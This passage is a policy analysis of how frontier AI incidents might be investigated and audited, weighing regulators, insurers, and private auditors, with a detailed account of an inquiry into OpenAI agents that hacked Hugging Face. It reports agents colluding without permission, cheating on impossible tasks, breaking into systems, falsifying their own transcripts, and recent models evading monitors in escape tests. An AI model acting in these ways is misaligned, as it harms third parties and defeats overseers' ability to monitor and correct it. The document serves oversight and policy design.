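A regulator that stands up to the industry may still have to answer to a president or minister who favours it. In the United States, Congress used to protect the leaders of some agencies by letting the president remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935 but has since removed most of it. In 2020 it ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In 2025 it let President Trump's dismissals of members of several commissions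 take effect while the lawsuits continued. In September 2026 Sunstein wrote that the Court had thrown independent agencies onto the "constitutional garbage heap", except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others.

Accident investigators are also vulnerable to dismissal. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice-chair of the NTSB, although by statute a president may remove board members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

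The president could therefore probably dismiss the members of a new AI commission over a finding that embarrassed the White House or a favoured company. Sunstein suggests that a president might publicly promise to respect the old protection. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would at least attract attention. Congress could do more by ordering the commission to publish its findings by a fixed date, so that dismissing an investigator would not be enough to suppress a report. Compulsory fees from developers could make the commission less dependent on annual budgets, although it might then worry about losing income if a developer left or failed.

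British ministers also have influence over regulators. In January 2025 they replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices the market power of large technology companies, with a former head of Amazon's British business. At the time, they were pressing regulators to do more for economic growth. A British AI regulator could come under similar pressure when ministers hope a developer will build a data centre.

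### Would insurers judge better?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), wants a different kind of private overseer. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares auditors chosen by developers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies, so the agencies competed to be lenient. Weil expects IVOs chosen by developers to do the same.

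Defenders of IVOs reply that the state can revoke the licence of any verifier that loses its independence, as Hadfield and Freedman propose in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. (Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs.) Weil answers that to notice a loss of independence, a government would need the same expertise it was trying to buy from the private sector. This is mostly right but slightly overstated, because checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. In Gujarat, checking a 20% sample was part of a package that worked.

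Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, set a premium, attach safety conditions to the policy and pay for harm the developer caused, up to a limit. It would lose money on claims if it underestimated the danger and lose the customer if it overestimated it. This changes the inequality a good deal, because an insurer pays for a danger it has overlooked even if nobody can show that it hid something. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could afford to pay, and neither task would require it to know which models are safe.

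Insurers have funded safety testing in other industries. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, now a well-known certifier of product safety, because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars for safety. A LawAI article, whose author works for an AI insurer, explains why funding by insurers can work. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for it, whereas an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains much more of the benefit.

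But insurers would first have to be able to assess the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers can't tell which models their customers are running or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses, and could charge more for developers that are hard to assess. Developers that wanted lower premiums would then have a reason to disclose more. This seems plausible for ordinary harms, as long as the law actually stops developers from operating without cover.

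Relying on insurers works much less well for catastrophes. Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Once a loss is big enough to bankrupt the insurer, a loss ten times bigger costs the insurer no more, so the premium stops reflecting the danger. For these risks, Weil would keep public oversight, require insurers to disclose their assessments and make them liable for false ones. Developers might also have to share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do.

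Insurers would also have little immediate reason to pay for long investigations of near misses. The Medicare breach, for example, did so little direct damage that there would have been almost nothing to claim. Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in near-miss cases, based on the size of the catastrophe the developer risked. But a court would first need someone to investigate how close the catastrophe had come.

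Only part of Weil's case against IVOs applies to auditors hired by the state. A developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor when officials choose one. But a state-contracted auditor, like an IVO, usually loses nothing if a model it passed later causes harm. To address this, the contract could allow the government to withhold part of the fee for several years and keep it if a failure emerged that the auditor should have found. That would be close to the vigilant incentive in the model by Bova et al. It would also require officials who could tell an excusable mistake from a careless one.

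### When the state is the client

An auditor hired by the state may also be afraid of losing its client. Suppose the state hires the auditor in the earlier example, and a minister has just welcomed the developer's plan for a large data centre. If an embarrassing report would raise the chance of losing the state's business by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. Hiding the failure still costs $2 million, so the auditor keeps quiet again. Nobody in the government has to ask it to, because a firm that depends on public contracts can guess what its client would like to hear.

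Governments sometimes prefer bad news about a developer, which can also distort a report. A minister who has promised a crackdown may welcome evidence that the developer was reckless, and officials who mishandled a warning may want the report to focus on the company's failings. An auditor working for the Australian government after the Medicare breach could have felt both pressures, since Services Australia had overlooked OpenAI's email.

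The auditor also needs the developer's goodwill, even when the state pays. Helpful staff at the developer can save the auditor weeks of work, and the auditor may want access to the developer's next model for its own research. METR, which took no fee from OpenAI, has acknowledged that its working relations with developers matter. A legal right to evidence would reduce this dependence, and the state's contract could bar the auditor from selling other services to the developer for a few years.

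A government could protect auditors from pressure by the state, their client, by giving the hiring to a body that is not responsible for attracting AI investment. That body could draw auditors at random from an approved panel and publish their instructions at the start. It could also appoint each auditor for a single non-renewable term, so that the auditor would have almost no future fees from that contract to lose. But the auditor would then have less reason to impress its client, and it would leave just as it had learned how the developer's systems work. Few firms can examine a frontier model, so the state might soon run out of replacements.

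## Technical expertise: people, tools and computing power

Few firms can examine a frontier model because the work requires several rare skills at once, and most people who have them can earn more at a developer. A dedicated regulator and an auditor hired by the state would recruit from the same small group, but they differ in how quickly they can hire people, how long they keep them and which secrets they can share with them.

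### What an investigation needs

If a government wanted its own explanation of the Medicare breach, it would first need people who can work out from logs what the agent did and in what order. Security specialists would judge what else the agent could have reached. Evaluation engineers would put the same model in a similar position hundreds of times to find out whether it often behaves this way. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, could look for signs that the reasons the agent wrote down were not the real causes of its actions.

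The team would also need someone who knows how the developer trains its models. An agent might force its way into a portal because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks and seldom penalised it for ignoring a refusal. An outsider can suspect this, but someone who has worked on such training knows which records would confirm it.

Testing dangerous models also requires a secure facility, because the test itself can do harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation by the institute in which agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, with help from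 the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. Private testers have had similar trouble. During an outside laboratory's test, a model hacked three companies. But if a regulator relied on a single public tester, a pause of several weeks would force it to delay decisions or make them without evidence.

Too little computing power slows an investigator down and can also make a model look safer than it is, which favours the developer. The British institute warned in July that cheaper tests may understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

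### What governments have

The British institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. AISI's job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* describes it as the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks, though an employer's advert is not a neutral source. The institute is much larger than the EU AI Office's evaluation unit, which has 36 people. Its annual budget was about £66 million in 2025, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

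AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to its US counterpart, CAISI, as a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so CAISI has apparently changed its name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024. To do the work the SAFE AI Act would give it, CAISI would need many more people than $10 million a year could pay for.

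Legal power and technical staff are therefore in different places: the EU has more of the first, and Britain has more of the second.

### What private evaluators have

Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR, a nonprofit in California, studies how well AI agents can work on their own and whether they might escape human control. It relies on donations, including about $17 million that philanthropists pledged in 2024 through a fund called the Audacious Project. Apollo Research, which started in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors.

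Specialists can produce detailed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task at the highest level, so Irregular could still use the tests to measure a stronger model.

Harder tests can be expensive to build. EquiStamp, another private evaluator, was asked for a harder version of a popular cyber test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that the company would have to buy information about such flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days with a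 new model rather than weeks. Extra money would help pay for harder tests, but hiring more engineers would do little to make up for the shorter testing time.

### Britain's hardest cyber test

The British institute's latest cyber test shows how much a public body can do. The test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps, a private security firm, helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and the institute planted no weakness for a model to find.

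Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the test network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. The new test favoured the models because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk.

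GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so its 12 runs probably cost only a few thousand dollars in model usage. The five months of skilled work must have cost far more, yet the two models beat the range the first time the institute tried them on it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Once a model succeeds every time, the test can't measure how much better the next model is. A government therefore has to keep budgeting for new tests, whether its own staff or a contractor builds them.

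The length of a test also matters. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break in, so a tester who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half of its successes as failures. That tester might have told ministers that a well-defended network was fairly safe.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Other work by the institute shows where its methods are reaching their limits. To catch an agent misbehaving, developers and testers often use a second AI model to read the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from developers, governments, universities and nonprofits for *Loss of Oversight*, which the institute published in May 2026. It warned that such oversight might get harder. The institute then tracked the problem in its tests of unreleased models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill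 and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

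Incidents will be harder to investigate if models' reasoning becomes less readable. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack examined what the agents had written as they worked, but a future inquiry may find much less text, or text that is misleading. Better interpretability research might eventually solve this problem. Until then, a private auditor would be no better able to investigate than a public one. A regulator could at least require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable, whereas an auditor could only report that they had stopped doing so.

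### Do private bodies know more?

AI developers clearly know more about AI than the state does, since their staff chose the training data and watched the training happen. People who favour private auditors often argue that this is true of the private sector in general, but an auditing firm doesn't share the developers' knowledge just because it is also a private company. Like the state, it is an outsider, and it may have seen fewer frontier models than the British institute has.

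A public tester can also compare unreleased models from competing developers, which none of those developers could do. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so private firms can build on it. Specialist firms still know more in some areas, which is presumably why the institute brought in SpecterOps. The argument for private expertise is strongest where the public team is small, as in Brussels, and weakest in London.

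Governments also have information that private auditors usually lack. Intelligence agencies know which hostile groups are trying to use AI and what those groups still find difficult, and this can help testers decide which abilities matter most. In 2024 the US institute set up a taskforce with defence, energy and homeland security officials to test models for national security risks. Contractors' staff can get security clearances, but that often takes months.

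Secret information is less useful in the test itself, because testers usually reach a frontier model through the developer's servers, and the developer receives anything they type. An agency that knew of an unpublished software flaw would be reluctant to reveal it that way. To keep the flaw secret, the agency would need to run the model on government computers, and the developer might refuse to hand over its most valuable product.

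### An expert regulator without AI experts

A regulator can be very good at its original job and still lack people who understand AI. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a Georgetown University study by Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), examined whether the FAA could regulate AI in aircraft and air traffic control. It found that the agency already had most of the legal powers it would need but did not appear to employ the experts to use them. For example, the FAA's checks on aircraft software assume that the same input always gives the same result and that engineers can trace what the software does back to a written requirement. Neither assumption fits AI well, and officials would need to understand both AI and aviation to write better checks.

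Corrigan and colleagues note that watchdogs warned for years that the FAA poorly supervised the outsiders it delegated certification to. They accept that outsourcing some AI work might make it safer and more efficient, but conclude that the FAA would still need plenty of its own AI experts. Their evidence is from July 2024, and the FAA may have hired more experts since. Their point about supervision probably still holds, and the MCAS case also illustrates it.

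The study also argues for using existing regulators, partly because it is probably easier to teach an aviation expert about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry that uses it. That makes sense for an AI system that helps to land an aircraft, but less so for a general-purpose model still in training, where the investigator has to understand the model itself.

### Pay, speed and memory

Corrigan and colleagues expected that a new American AI agency would take years to fund and staff fully. Britain's experience suggests that this estimate was right, but also that a public body can be useful before it is fully staffed. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023. It published test results in 2024 and had more than 100 technical staff about three years after it started.

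A regulator might find it harder to recruit than the institute does. Many researchers join the institute to study new models, and fewer may want to prepare a case for a fine. The institute says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

Pay is another difficulty. In 2025 the institute advertised research and engineering jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising research jobs in the United States at more than $300,000, not counting any shares in the company. Some people accept less for the sake of public service, but a government can't count on finding enough of them.

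A private auditor is freer to match the salaries that developers pay and can move staff onto a new case within days, whereas a government may take months to fill a post. The state still pays those salaries through the auditor's fee, unless it can pass on the bill. One review that Britain's FCA contracted out cost £257,940, enough to pay a researcher at the top of the institute's 2025 scale for more than a year and a half. Hiring an auditor is therefore better value for rare incidents than for tests the state has to run every month, where it is poor value.

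When a contract ends, the auditors who learned how a developer stores its logs, or which of its answers needed checking, move on to other clients. The government can insist on keeping the test software, the data and the working notes. If it doesn't, it may have to pay for the same work again, and the contractor could charge developers to practice on the tests. Even with the notes, some knowledge will usually be missing, so at least one official should work alongside the contractor throughout.

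Public bodies also lose knowledge when their staff leave. The British institute had an interim director in June 2026 and a chief executive by December. It has partly protected itself against this loss by writing things down, and in June it published some of its evaluation software, according to AISI. Other governments can use this software without hiring the people who wrote it.

### The same few people

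Many of the people who test frontier models used to help build them. Jade Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI. The British government made her vice-chair of its AI Security Institute (AISI) in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the institute. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit from which METR emerged before becoming head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024.

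Hiring people from AI developers is one of the few ways for a government to learn how those companies really work. But an investigator hired this way may have to question former colleagues, or may hope to return to the company one day. Investigators could also still own shares in their former employer worth far more than a government salary, and they should have to sell them or stay out of cases involving that company. Long bans on moving between developers and government would do more harm in AI than in banking, since they would keep out many of the people who know enough to be useful.

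New public bodies would also compete with each other and with private auditors for the same people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of auditors, and even the British institute has only a little over 100 technical staff. If the United States, the European Union and Australia all started hiring at once, they would mostly push up salaries and take people from METR and the British institute. Governments could ease the shortage by recruiting people from other fields for some of the work. Someone who has spent ten years investigating computer break-ins already knows how to preserve logs and reconstruct events, and would mainly need to learn how AI agents behave.

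The Australian Computer Society wants the government to set clear requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. According to Information Age, the society's chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "How will we know they have the capability to do the job?" Australia's AI Safety Institute can get some help from its British counterpart, though the British staff have their own models to test. The two institutes agreed in May to work together on good practice in evaluation and share research findings.

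The government could give applicants, whether job candidates or firms bidding for a contract, the logs of a staged break-in by an AI agent and see whether they find the cause. This could answer Ralson's question, which a qualification in accounting or computer science wouldn't. Someone would have to build the exercise and update it as agents changed, but the government could use it to judge public and private investigators by the same standard.

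## Access to evidence: what an investigator is allowed to see

Even a skilled investigator needs access to an agent's logs, and usually only the developer has a copy. OpenAI gave investigators of the Hugging Face hack a large amount of evidence, but no law required it to give them access, and it set most of the limits on what they could examine and publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began working together, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research for an outside investigation. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist did the work on OpenAI's premises.

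The investigators could examine events from 26 June to 13 July. They had seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, why they acted as they did and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed, and METR said it had. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to beat in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

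The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. At first they had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. It invited the investigators back for two days in early August, and for two more after they pointed out in their second draft that the evidence was incomplete. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

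The extra evidence changed the findings. Until the last visit, the investigators had mistaken the name of one of the main organising agents for the name of a phase in the agents' project. If OpenAI had limited them to two days, that mistake would probably have gone into the published report. The larger collection also let them check for gaps. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

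The investigators could not examine the main model, an internal research model that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on. OpenAI had since switched it off and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the test with easier tasks or different instructions to see whether the model would still misbehave. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

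The terms also excluded several of the most important questions: how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had responded. Agents had been communicating without permission since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the agreed dates.

### Altered records and unreliable helpers

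Some of these agents had tampered with the record of what they did. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, and none gave the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. A developer can reduce this problem by sending logs straight to a separate system that its agents cannot reach.

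The three investigators could not read all the evidence in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

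The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. A rival company's model might have been more detached, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. A model with published weights, running on the investigators' own computers, would avoid both problems if it were capable enough.

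### How much control OpenAI kept

OpenAI used its right to remove non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some of the explanation of how the main model was trained and used. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. METR and Redwood state at the top of the report that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

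The hope of future access can also tempt investigators to soften a report, much as the hope of a future fee can. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". He wanted to know what the company knew and when. Some readers were harsher, arguing that nobody should call a report independent if its subject can edit it, and that METR should have refused terms that left out the origins of the attack.

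METR's defence is that it disclosed these limits, that OpenAI twice gave it more than it had first agreed to, and that bringing in outsiders so early set "an excellent precedent". The defence is convincing about the agents' behaviour, because without the inquiry the public would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what its agents did and why, and refusing the terms would probably not have produced better ones.

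It is much less convincing about the company's behaviour, because the public still depends mainly on OpenAI for that information. The company published its own 37-page report on the same day, and Forlini (2026) sets out the report's timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack, and said so publicly a day later. It admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so no outsider has established who saw those signals or why nobody acted on them.

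### What the law required

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

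The wording of the law supports Snow. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published together with proposals for California, explains that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm or major damage. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. A catastrophe counts if it kills or seriously injures 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, is the closest to what happened. But it counts only if the deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer decides whether it does.

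Governor Newsom evidently thought the definition too narrow as well. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), in which he told officials to recommend a new one "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". The recommendations came out on 18 November and include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are not yet law, but Newsom plans another order so that agencies can start preparing before the legislature acts (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

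OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models in training and testing, but with a narrow definition of an incident. The wording quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* would apply the law to conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which may be a more worrying sign of what a future model could do inside a developer.

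California would have learned little even from a reportable incident. According to LawAI, a developer only has to say when the incident happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use, and give a "short and plain" description. Cal OES cannot demand a follow-up or a technical investigation. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but only of assessments they have chosen to make. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

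OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face hack, though it may not have been required to. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and "property" seems to mean physical things. The European Commission's guidance and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding law.

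The act may not cover a purely internal model either, since it generally applies to models on the EU market. The AI Office had a stronger claim to a report in this case because the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, and it might have had no claim if the internal model had acted alone. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software library, with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach.

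GovAI notes that the reporting rules in the EU AI Act do not require an outside investigation. The Commission could still send experts under Article 92.

American officials can investigate too, though mostly to find out whether someone broke the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an inquiry into the hack, and state prosecutors have general powers to obtain evidence. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for records, with little success. Individual members cannot compel a company to answer, so a committee would have to issue a subpoena.

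### What developers should report and keep

GovAI makes seven recommendations for closing these gaps. To bring more incidents to light, it would make developers report near misses, extend the rules to training, evaluation and internal use, and test "safe harbor" arrangements that protect companies that report early and candidly. It would also specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable attribution of agents, which would presumably help a victim find out whose agents had attacked it. Serious incidents and near misses would trigger independent investigations. Developers would then have to plan repairs and share the lessons with the rest of the industry, and someone would check that the repairs were made.

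LawAI's proposals for California are more detailed about what should trigger a report. A developer would report certain observable events, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone was harmed. This is easier to apply than a test of whether catastrophic risk has increased, because an engineer can usually tell whether a model got around its controls. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

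A wider definition would produce many more reports. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents at frontier developers. If 10,000 incidents each needed as much computing as METR used, the total cost would be $4 billion. Most reports would therefore have to be short and automatic, with full investigations reserved for the few serious or puzzling incidents.

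An incident report is of limited use if the evidence behind it has been lost. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. The Hugging Face inquiry gives a fairly good idea of what evidence they should have to keep.

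| What to keep | What it can show | What happened in the Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's actions, with exact times | The order of events | Investigators had to reconstruct most of the times |
| The agents' written reasoning | Why they acted | Investigators could read it but publish only 30 direct quotations |
| Messages and shared files | Whether agents worked together | OpenAI made the copy after agents could have altered the originals |
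| The exact version of the model | Whether it would behave the same way again | OpenAI had encrypted the main model and nobody could run it |
| Instructions, tools and permissions | What the agents were told and allowed to do | Investigators described the instructions; OpenAI's own report left out the prompt |
| Training records | How the behaviour developed | Outside the agreed questions |
| Alerts, staff messages and decisions | What the company knew, and when | Outside the agreed questions |

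LawAI suggests keeping evidence of an incident for five years, which is long enough for most investigations and for researchers to compare the incident with the behaviour of later models. But a duty that begins with the incident doesn't protect the evidence if nobody has noticed the incident. OpenAI, for example, may have taken as long as 54 days to find the Medicare breach. If it had deleted ordinary logs after 30 days, it could have lost much of the evidence before anyone looked for it.

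The law therefore also needs to require developers to keep all logs for a shorter period, perhaps six months or a year, with the five-year rule applying once the developer discovers or suspects an incident. Storing billions of runs would be expensive, so developers might keep full records for agents with access to other systems and only a sample of the rest. The public's conversations with a chatbot would need different rules, because they can contain private information and are rarely relevant to a break-in by an internal agent.

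Keeping the model itself costs much less. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. But someone could steal the model. Encrypting it, as OpenAI did, is a sensible precaution if an investigator can still have it decrypted and run in a secure facility.

### If a regulator could demand the records

A regulator with compulsory powers could have chosen the period it investigated. It would probably have started with the first unauthorised messages in May and continued until OpenAI regained control of its systems. It could have demanded the monitoring alerts and staff messages from those weeks, and questioned the people who received them. In the United States, a company generally cannot withhold its business records on the ground that they might incriminate it, but an employee can refuse to answer questions if the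 answers might incriminate them personally.

The regulator could also have ordered OpenAI to make the main model available for tests. These would have helped explain how the model came to behave as it did, which is the most important question for future safety. The investigators could have changed one condition at a time, for instance by giving the agents only tasks they could complete, and compared the results with the training records.

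But the value of a right to demand evidence depends on what the investigator asks for. OpenAI made its first selection of 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and a company could reasonably have handed over the same selection if subpoenaed for records of the attack. The investigators learned that it was incomplete because they understood the material and kept asking. A regulator would need people who could do the same, and it should test any collection it received by tracing a random sample, as METR did.

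A regulator might also have been slower. METR and Redwood began work eight days after OpenAI took responsibility for the hack, and published their report four weeks later. Lawyers could easily have spent those four weeks arguing over the scope of a subpoena. OpenAI's researchers were open and helpful with METR, but they might have said much less to an official who could later recommend a fine. Aviation deals with this by giving accident investigators strong powers to obtain evidence but no power to punish, and an AI investigator could work the same way.

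LawAI wants Cal OES to have most of these powers. The office could compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems involved and publish what it found. It could also bring in outside experts to examine those systems. California could enforce its demands more easily than Australia could, because many frontier developers have their headquarters in the state.

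### Lending the power to an auditor

A state can use its powers to get evidence to a private auditor in two ways. Officials can demand the evidence themselves and pass it on. This keeps the power with the state but slows the work, because every new request has to go through officials. Alternatively, a statute can let officials authorise a named auditor to inspect systems and request records directly, and can treat refusing the auditor as refusing the state. The second way suits AI incidents better, because investigators often don't know which log they need next until they have read the previous one.

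With a power like this, the same three people could have started with the events in May, asked for the complete set of transcripts on the first day, and stayed until they had finished. They could also have written more freely, since the state would have sent them next time whether or not OpenAI invited them. Much of the informality could have remained, because fellow researchers would still have been asking the questions.

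METR would still have needed OpenAI's goodwill for its other research, and an auditor in that position may hesitate to use its full authority. It would help if officials signed the formal demands, so that any dispute would be between the developer and the state. Officials should also decide what the auditor must investigate, and the auditor should have to report to them any request the developer refuses.

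Developers will reasonably want limits on a private firm that can go through their records. The firm's authority could cover one developer and one incident and expire with the contract. The developer should be able to challenge an excessive demand in court, and the court would need to rule within days. American courts have generally allowed private parties to help a public agency when the agency keeps the final decision. In 2025, for example, the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's use of a private company to help run a subsidy fund, because the company was subordinate to the commission. A law that let an auditor compel evidence and impose penalties on its own authority would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

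Newsom's September order also asked California officials to study whether large developers should have to keep independent verification organisations (IVOs) on site for periodic audits and evaluations. It moved the deadline for the state's IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027. An IVO already on site might preserve evidence within hours of an incident. But under the present law the developer would choose the IVO, which would have no power of its own to demand anything, so the developer could refuse to show it the logs.

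### Trade secrets and security clearance

OpenAI said it made many of its cuts to protect its intellectual property. Some of that concern is legitimate, since details of how a company trains its models could be very valuable to a competitor. But it justifies restricting publication much more than restricting what an investigator sees, because investigators can keep what they read confidential, as tax inspectors and bank examiners routinely do.

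An investigator should therefore see the full evidence and write a full report, and any dispute should be about what the public version leaves out. The developer could propose cuts and give reasons for them, and a public official could decide, with a right of appeal to a court. OpenAI instead decided which non-public information to remove, and METR could only say whether anything important was missing. An official might well have agreed to cut the details of the main model's training, but competitors seem unlikely to have learned much more from 100 quotations than from 30.

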